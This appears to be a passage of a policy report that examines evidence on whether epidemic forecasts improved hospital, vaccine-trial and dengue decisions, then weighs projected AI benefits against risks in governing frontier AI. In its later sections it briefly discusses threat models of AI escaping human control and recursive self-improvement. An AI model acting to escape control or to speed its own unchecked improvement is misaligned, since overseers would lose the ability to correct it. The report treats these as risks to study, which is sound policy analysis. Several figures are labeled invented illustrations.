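Officials in New Mexico wanted to know hospital needs two to four weeks ahead. Castro, Shelley and colleagues (2021), in *How New Mexico Leveraged a COVID-19 Case Forecasting Model*, describe a tool that used case forecasts to predict how many hospital beds, intensive care beds and ventilators would be in use. They write that health systems used the forecasts to plan staffing, equipment and patient transfers. They measured the forecasts' accuracy but not whether patients did better. Their results also show that a percentage error can be a poor guide to practical consequences. Ventilator forecasts for the state's northwest were off by 55% to 75%, but this amounted to about three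 machines.

In São Paulo, managers at Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein used daily estimates of COVID-19 admissions to decide how many elective operations to perform over the next seven days, according to *Is it possible to estimate the number of patients with COVID-19*. The estimates also guided hiring and supplies. This is good evidence that a forecast changed decisions, but it doesn't show whether the hospital would have done worse by only watching its own admissions.

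Austin's staged alerts have a better-documented outcome. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* that the city tightened restrictions when the seven-day average of COVID-19 admissions passed set thresholds. They used an epidemic model to choose the thresholds, searching across 300 simulated epidemics for those that kept intensive care within capacity at least 95% of the time with the least disruption. The first thresholds they found were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day for the three stricter stages. In a separate set of simulations, this plan exceeded capacity 2.7% of the time and needed a median of 14 days under the strictest rules. A plan with thresholds modeled on France's exceeded capacity 38% of the time and needed 39 days. The comparison is biased toward Austin's plan because the same model was used to design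 and test it.

In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, so the team lowered the thresholds for the stricter stages. City leaders worried that an abrupt change would damage public trust, so they waited to announce it until admissions began to rise. The strictest stage began on December 23, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on January 12.

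By late March 2021, Austin's Travis County had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. For a county of about 1.3 million people, that is a difference of roughly 1,100 deaths. Houston's Harris County had reported 120 per 100,000, and the same calculation using its rate gives a difference of about 600. These differences don't measure lives saved by the alerts, because Yang and colleagues did not adjust for age, income, health or work. In addition, any benefit came from the restrictions, which the city might have imposed at about the same time without a model.

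Better weekly forecasts would not have changed the triggers, which depended on admissions that hospitals had already reported. The city also had three-week forecasts, which *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes as a guide to policy and resource allocation. *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, a commentary on that work, praises the team for designing its forecasts around what city officials said they needed.

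### Choosing sites for a vaccine trial

A vaccine trial needs a certain number of infections among its participants before researchers can judge whether the vaccine works, and it reaches that number sooner where the disease is spreading quickly. Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug business, therefore worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to predict where COVID-19 would be common in autumn 2020. Their model, DELPHI, is unrelated to the Carnegie Mellon forecasting group. Park (2021) explains in *Behind Covid-19 vaccine development* that the team had to predict four months ahead and that local investigators also helped choose the sites. Although its developers describe DELPHI as machine learning, it is built around a mechanistic model that divides people into 11 groups.

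The developers report in *Data-Driven COVID-19 Vaccine Development for Janssen* that DELPHI identified hotspots with more than 90% accuracy, shortened the trial by six to eight weeks (about 33%), and reduced enrollment by 15,000 people (about 25%). If these figures are right, this is probably the most valuable use of an epidemic forecast described here, because it brought a vaccine to regulators sooner.

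The number of infections in a trial is roughly the number of participants multiplied by the weekly infection rate and the number of weeks. For a trial with 25% fewer people and 33% less time to record the same number of infections, the weekly rate must be about twice what Janssen had planned for (1 ÷ (0.75 × 0.67) ≈ 2). Choosing good sites may explain only part of this doubling. INFORMS's *2022 Edelman Finalist*, a prize citation, compares the trial's length with Janssen's original timeline, so the claimed saving includes any general rise in infections that the company had not expected.

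There probably was such a rise. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) checked a second model that Janssen had consulted. The number of diagnosed cases fell within the model's predicted range in only 27 of 72 places, and in 78% of the other 45 the model had predicted too few. For Paris, it predicted that at most 0.52% of people would test positive over 30 days, but 3.7% did. Wrong guesses about future restrictions explain only part of the error. Cases fell within the range in two of the 21 places where the modelers had guessed wrong, and in only 25 of the 51 where they had guessed right. Because cases were higher than expected in so many places, a trial at other sites might also have finished early.

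DELPHI could still have helped Janssen choose sites. As in allocation scoring, the model only needed to rank places correctly, even if its predicted infection levels were wrong everywhere. A fair test would compare infection rates at the chosen sites with rates at the sites Janssen would have picked without the model. The developers' abstract mentions no such comparison.

### Dengue alarms in Mexico

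Dengue spreads through mosquitoes, so health workers who receive an early warning can treat breeding sites and spray homes before an outbreak grows. Mexico uses a tool called EWARS, which predicts outbreaks from weather, mosquito and case data. *Early warning and response system for dengue outbreaks* (Sanchez Tejeda, Benitez Valladares and colleagues, 2023) reports that EWARS caught 97% of outbreaks in retrospective tests and gave six to eight weeks' warning. Control teams lose about two of those weeks to late data and weekly work schedules.

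In *Validation of the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks*, Benitez-Valladares, Kroeger and colleagues (2021) studied 11 districts that had alarms in 2017. Two of them went on to have outbreaks. Mosquito control started later and reached fewer homes in those two than in the other nine. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four control measures analyzed, but not for indoor spraying. They conclude that districts that responded to the alarms in time prevented outbreaks.

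This study compares strong responses with weak ones, but all 11 districts had alarms, so it can't show what happens without a forecast. Both districts with outbreaks were in the state of Nuevo León, where local conditions may have favored dengue. When no outbreak follows an alarm, researchers can't directly tell whether the response prevented one or the alarm was false.

The retrospective tests, in which 68% of alarms were correct, offer a rough check. If that rate had held in 2017 and the response had made no difference, seven or eight of the 11 districts should have had outbreaks. Only two did. Successful prevention could explain the difference, but so could a quiet year for dengue or a higher rate of false alarms in live use. Benitez-Valladares and colleagues call for stronger studies of effectiveness and cost. Mexico decided to adopt the tool nationally in 2018 without waiting for such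 studies.

### Why the evidence is so thin

No study appears to have measured how many lives a more accurate forecasting model has saved. Gerding and colleagues searched applied forecasting papers for explicit links between how people scored a forecast and how they used it, and found none. *Early warning systems (EWSs) for chikungunya, dengue, malaria, yellow fever, and Zika* reports that most warning systems for these mosquito-borne diseases have stayed in universities, and that few researchers have tested whether the systems reduce outbreaks.

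Such a study would be hard to do. In the cost-loss example, raising the share of surges caught from 60% to 70% changes what the hospital does in only 2% of weeks. Over a 26-week season, that is about one changed decision for every two hospitals. Researchers would need very many hospitals to detect an effect on deaths, even if each changed decision helped. Introducing the first forecast changes the decision in 20% of weeks, so a trial of forecasting against no forecasting would have ten times as many changed decisions. It would also be easier to run in places that don't already have public forecasts.

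### Forecasts for places without modeling teams

The same calculation supports the idea that AI-written forecasts may be worth most in places that have no forecasts yet. A better model helps a US state only slightly, because the state already has forecasts. A county or country with none could gain more from its first usable forecast, even if the model that produced it would rank in the middle among US models.

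Fair evidence suggests that simple forecasts can spread to new places. Mexico uses free software to publish weekly dengue predictions for 137 localities. In a field test in 30 districts of Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico, *Early warning and response system (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* found that health officers were generally satisfied with the tool but preferred open-access software to commercial software, and the developers switched. Castro and colleagues think health departments elsewhere could reuse their New Mexico method by adding local hospital data to existing case forecasts. Forecasting is new even in some rich countries. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's first winter forecasting program for respiratory diseases, which started in 2025. Public health officials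 received weekly reports with forecasts up to 28 days ahead, although the flu and RSV data came from only four hospitals.

These examples show that people can set up forecasts cheaply and that officials will accept them, but not that health improved. Data and staff also usually cost more than the software. Ten countries joined the first discussions of EWARS in 2012, five with strong surveillance took part in the next stage, and only three had data complete enough to validate it. Mexico then spent years connecting separate databases for cases, mosquitoes and weather, and COVID-19 took staff away from the work.

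A district also needs people and supplies to act on a warning. If control teams can prevent only half the harm from a surge, the first forecast in the example is worth 0.04 a week instead of 0.28. Money for more nurses or mosquito control may then do more good than any forecast.

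## How much weight a projected benefit should get in a governance decision

A government that restricts AI gives up some benefits to reduce some risks, so it has to judge how much the promised benefits are worth. One way is to start with the size that promoters claim and multiply it by a fraction for each way the benefit could shrink:

$$B = S \times p \times m \times d \times r$$

*S* is the claimed size of the benefit, such as deaths prevented per year, and *p* is the chance that the claimed performance holds in live use. *m* is the share of that benefit that existing tools would not provide anyway, *d* is the share of the remainder that reaches decisions and improves them, and *r* is the share of what is left that the proposed rule would remove or delay. *B* is the resulting estimate of the benefit that the rule would remove or delay. People who credit AI's benefits and people who discount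 them can both use the formula, and they will disagree mostly about *p*.

### An illustrative example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer claims that AI-written flu forecasts would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, compared with having no forecasts. In the cost-loss example, the upgrade accounted for about a fifth of the upgraded forecast's total savings, so *m* is 0.2. Four steps with an 80% chance each gave a combined chance of 41%, so *d* is 0.4.

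For *p*, the starting point is the earlier assumption that one new model in five would really beat a hub's ensemble. A win on corrected past data raised that to 31%. Suppose a truly better model finishes a live season ahead of the ensemble 80% of the time. A model that isn't better does so 15% of the time, which is roughly the share of entries that managed it in 2025–26. After Google's live win, the chance becomes

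$$\frac{0.31 \times 0.80}{0.31 \times 0.80 + 0.69 \times 0.15} \approx 0.71.$$

| Evidence so far | *p* | Deaths prevented per year (*S* × *p* × *m* × *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16 |
| Win on corrected past data | 31% | 25 |
| First live season ahead of the ensemble | 71% | 57 |
| Second live season also ahead | 93% | 74 |
| Second live season behind | 36% | 29 |

Using the results from the live season more than doubles the estimate, while using the better results from the retrospective test adds only nine prevented deaths. The rows don't describe exactly the same system, because Google changed its method between the two tests.

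Complete certainty about accuracy would raise the estimate from 57 to only 80, because *m* and *d* limit it. A good study of how hospitals use forecasts could therefore matter more than another season in which the model outperforms its competitors. If the study showed that *d* was 0.8, the estimate would double, and if *d* was 0.1, it would fall to 14. In a place with no existing forecasts, *m* would be 1 and the same claim would count for five times as much, provided that *p* and *d* were as high there.

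Multiplying fractions can also make an estimate too low. If somebody guesses each of four fractions 20% too low, the product is 59% too low. The formula also caps the benefit at the claimed size, although some technologies turn out more useful than their promoters expected. A 5% chance of a benefit ten times the claimed size would add half of *S* to the expected value, before multiplying by the other fractions.

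### Official guidance on optimism bias

Governments already correct for overly optimistic projections in other fields. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) is mandatory for major public spending proposals and also covers the appraisal of regulations. It defines optimism bias as a demonstrated tendency to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs and delays. Appraisers must adjust for it explicitly, using the average gap between what earlier appraisals predicted and what happened.

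Appraisers can adjust a project's forecast using statistics on similar projects, a method known as reference class forecasting. For transport projects, the UK government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* calls this taking an "outside view". If a department's last ten software projects delivered 60% of their predicted savings on average, an eleventh projected to save £10 million would be counted as saving £6 million. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends then adjusting for whatever is unusual about the project.

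Forecast hubs provide an unusually good reference class for *p* because they record failures as well as successes. No similar reference class exists for *d*, because hardly anyone has measured how forecasts affect patients. The supplementary guidance offers generic percentages for projects that lack their own data, but these cover costs and delays, so they don't help estimate an AI benefit.

The other fractions also have counterparts in the guidance. The Green Book separates additionality (outcomes that an intervention causes) from deadweight (outcomes that would have happened anyway), which is the distinction behind *m*. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* lists user adoption among the uncertain assumptions to test, and warns against counting a benefit twice. Double counting is a danger with AI and disease because promoters of better forecasts, faster vaccine trials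 and smarter hospital staffing could all claim the same prevented death.

Applying this guidance mechanically to a rule that restricts AI would adjust the estimate in the wrong direction. The appraisal would count the lost benefit of AI as a cost of the rule, and the standard adjustment raises costs, so it would increase an estimate that AI's promoters had probably already made too high. The adjustment is meant to correct the estimates of people who want their own proposal approved. It makes more sense to correct each estimate based on the past errors of whoever produced it. This would lower AI developers' estimates of benefits and regulators' estimates of how much risk their rule removes.

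### Does the forecasting benefit depend on frontier AI?

Many proposed AI rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of machine learning's success in epidemic forecasting came from other models. Flusion won the 2023–24 season with gradient boosting and an autoregression, and Chronos-2 is small enough to run on a laptop. A rule on frontier models would not apply to either, so *r* is zero for their benefits.

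By contrast, Google's ERA needs a large language model to write its forecasting programs, but it has not always needed the best one available. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google designed for speed and low cost, wrote the programs in the COVID-19 study. The winning flu entry ran from November 2025 to May 2026, so it could not have used any model released later.

Stronger language models seem to write better forecasting programs, although the 22% gain from a newer Gemini model was measured on past weeks and could be much smaller in live forecasts. On the same task, GPT-5 came within 3% of the best score, so forecasters would not depend on a single developer.

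ERA's finished programs are ordinary Python code, so a health agency could keep running them after a ban on the AI model that wrote them. It would still need people to revise them when a new strain arrived or hospitals changed their reporting. Frontier AI therefore matters mostly for future improvements and for places that have nobody to write or revise a forecasting model.

### What a 60-to-90-day wait would cost

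*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible five-part US law on frontier AI. One part is a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt a wait that long without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

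The wait restricts only one use of a new model. A forecasting team with access could use it to write flu programs on the first day. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, notes that the new model may still be used for safety and security work during that time. The wait would affect forecasters only by delaying later models.

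*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A single 60-day wait can't delay progress by much more than 60 days, so the 126 days presumably build up over several generations of AI models, and the next one alone would probably be less than 126 days late.

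Continuing the invented example, suppose the next generation of language models would improve flu forecasts enough to prevent another 14 deaths a year, on top of the current 57. A 126-day delay to that improvement would mean a one-time loss of about five lives, averaged over the year, but the actual loss would depend on the season. A delay from May to September would lead to no additional deaths because there is little flu to forecast, while one that began in late November would take up 70% of a 26-week flu season and lead to about ten.

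A ban would cost far more. The table compares three rules over ten years, the Green Book's standard period for appraising regulations:

| Rule | What flu forecasters would lose | Deaths no longer prevented in ten years | Share of the benefit lost (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | The next improvement comes four months late | 5 | 0.7% |
| Ban on models stronger than today's | The next improvement | 140 | 20% |
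| Ban on all large language models | AI-written forecasts, present and future | 710 | 100% |

The figure in the last row is too high if agencies keep using existing programs. A ban on machine learning in general would also take away gradient boosting, and the loss would be larger than any in the table.

Limits on capability fall somewhere between a wait and a ban. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would work much like a wait if regulators raised it every year. If they never raised it, it would be a ban on stronger models, and forecasters would lose the 140 in the second row.

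Other parts of Amodei's outline could affect forecasters more than the waiting period. According to Parekh, outside testers or the government could block a model's release, and capability thresholds could block its deployment until safety measures catch up. If a model were blocked, forecasters would lose only the benefit it offered over the best model still available.

Any delay would also postpone benefits much larger than better flu forecasts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If such cures would save a million lives a year (another invented figure), a 126-day delay would lead to about 345,000 deaths if the cures were certain to arrive, and an expected 34,500 if their chance of arriving were 10%.

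The UK government's guidance recommends calculating a switching value in such cases, which is the value of an uncertain quantity at which the decision changes. If the disaster would kill 100 million people and the cures have a 10% chance of arriving, the wait saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than about 0.03 percentage points. If the cures were certain, the reduction would have to be 0.35 points. If flu forecasts were the only loss, 0.000005 points would be enough. The forecasting benefit is therefore a poor argument against the wait, and any good argument has to rest on benefits that no forecast hub has tested.

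### How far the forecasting record generalizes

AI has done much better in some other sciences than in epidemic forecasting. Most of the difference probably comes from how much data there is, whether the underlying rules stay the same, and how easily people can check an answer.

| Task | Data to learn from | Stability of the rules | How people check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Decades of global records | Fixed physics, and forecasts don't change the weather | Against observations, within days |
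| Protein structure | About 170,000 known structures in 2020 | Fixed physics and chemistry | By laboratory experiment |
| Mathematics | A huge literature, plus practice problems | Fixed | By software, if the proof is in formal code |
| Seasonal flu | About five winters of full hospital data, plus older records | Strains, immunity, behavior and reporting change | Against hospital counts, within weeks |
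| A new pandemic | Almost none at first | Unknown, and people respond to forecasts | Within weeks, but warnings can change the outcome |

Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast, which it described in *Science* in 2023, on 39 years of records at six-hour intervals, or about 57,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere. In 2020, the company entered its protein model AlphaFold in a contest that works much like a forecast hub, because teams had to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's predictions were close to experimental accuracy for most of the proteins.

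Mathematics may be the most favorable of these fields. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts on open problems, and the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. Checking such a proof doesn't require waiting for real-world events, so an AI system can practice on as many problems as its developer can afford.

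The modest flu results of 2013 to 2025 were no reason to expect modest results in mathematics, and the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence that AI can predict the next pandemic. Unlike the other successes, Google's flu win suggests that AI-written programs can cope when data are scarce and the rules shift, as in much of public health.

Curing diseases has some features of the easier fields and some of the harder ones. Human biology changes far more slowly than flu immunity does, and laboratories produce large amounts of data. But testing whether a drug works requires a trial in people, which often takes years. ERA found good forecasting programs by scoring 2,000 versions in each search, and nobody can run 2,000 clinical trials for each drug search. AI can search quickly among protein structures or simulated molecules, where candidates are easy to check, but the resulting drugs still need trials.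 A high *p* for protein structures therefore doesn't justify an equally high *p* for cures within ten years.

### Should claims about risk face the same test?

Governments that discount promised benefits but accept feared harms at full size will restrict AI too much. This is a serious objection, because forecasts of AI disasters have even less of a track record than forecasts of AI benefits. No forecasting hub scores predictions that AI will escape human control. Frightening forecasts can also be badly wrong, like the predicted epidemic death tolls that Ioannidis and colleagues collected.

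The same formula also applies to the benefit that a rule's supporters claim for it. Here *S* is the harm they fear, *p* is the chance that the danger is real, and *m* is the share of that harm that other safeguards would not prevent. The remaining fractions represent how well companies comply and how much of the danger the rule removes.

The waiting period loses some of its claimed benefit under this test. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's argument from September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that a 60-day wait would provide between a sixth and a third of that time. Häggström made a cruder estimate for Anthropic's 14-day version, assuming six more generations of models before people lose control, and got 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate for 14 days is less than half as long. Neither estimate has a track record, so both should be discounted too.

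One reply from people who give more weight to risks is that a disaster that could kill hundreds of millions of people matters even if it is unlikely. The Green Book warns that ordinary confidence intervals often fail to capture such rare extremes. But *S* already includes severity. If severity also excused a claim from scrutiny, anyone could win the argument by describing a worse disaster or a more wonderful cure. Severity does favor caution in the special case of human extinction, which would also destroy every later benefit of AI. That is a much larger loss than getting those benefits a few months late.

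Another reply is that a delayed benefit still arrives, while some disasters are permanent. Waiting is then valuable because people can learn more before they commit. Suppose that using a new model to build its successor produces 100 units of benefit if the model is safe and 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that 5% of new models are dangerous. The expected value of going ahead at once is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. If waiting reduces the expected value by 5 units but lets researchers catch half of the dangerous models, the expected value rises to 65. Waiting is better than going ahead at once if researchers catch more than 10% of the dangerous models.

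A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports one encouraging sign. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei said helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count doesn't show how much risk the company removed, though, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

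Delay also does permanent harm to people who die before a treatment arrives. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also argues that a pause could let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, which might be just as hard to undo. These arguments are stronger against an open-ended ban than against a wait of two or three months, but an agency that can extend the wait could turn it into something closer to a ban.

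A further reply concerns who bears the harm. AI companies and their customers collect much of the benefit, while a disaster would also strike people who never agreed to the risk. The UK government asks appraisers to consider who gains and who loses, and lets them give more weight to money that goes to poorer groups:

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3}$$

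Under the weighting formula, a pound that goes to a group with half the median income counts as about £2.50. The formula applies to money, not lives, but the same concern for the worse off applies to the people who would lose most from a delay. They may well live in places with few doctors and no forecasts, where even a mediocre new tool could help. That favors rules, such as a waiting period, that slow the development of stronger models but leave existing ones available to health services.

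The same test can justify discounting benefits and risks by different amounts. Missing evidence should count most against a claim that somebody could easily have tested. A company that advertises a better flu model but never enters it in a live forecasting hub deserves suspicion, because entering is easy and the results come within months. Nobody can run a live trial of an AI catastrophe, so the lack of one is weak evidence either way. The same is true of claims that AI would help stop the next pandemic, which nobody can test in advance either.

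### Rules that produce evidence

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as use it. They want policymakers to look for ways to get evidence faster when experts disagree about a category of risk. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy* adds that policymakers should help scientists form a consensus, including about what remains uncertain.

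CDC did something like this for flu forecasting. Its hub let anyone check each spring what experts might otherwise have argued about for years. In the invented example, a second live season would move the estimate from 57 deaths prevented a year to either 74 or 29, at little extra cost. A health agency considering AI forecasts can therefore reasonably run them beside its current ones for a winter before deciding.

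Amodei's outline contains some comparable measures for risk, including disclosure of serious incidents and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. They would produce useful evidence, but far more slowly than a forecast hub does. In the example of the waiting period, the wait was worthwhile if it exposed a dangerous model in more than 0.5% of cases. If ten waits exposed none, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 0.5% would take about 600 waits that exposed none.

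Regulators will therefore have to rely mostly on evidence about the steps that could lead to a disaster, some of which are measurable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. This is direct evidence about the process that the waiting period is supposed to slow, though it doesn't show that a disaster is likely.
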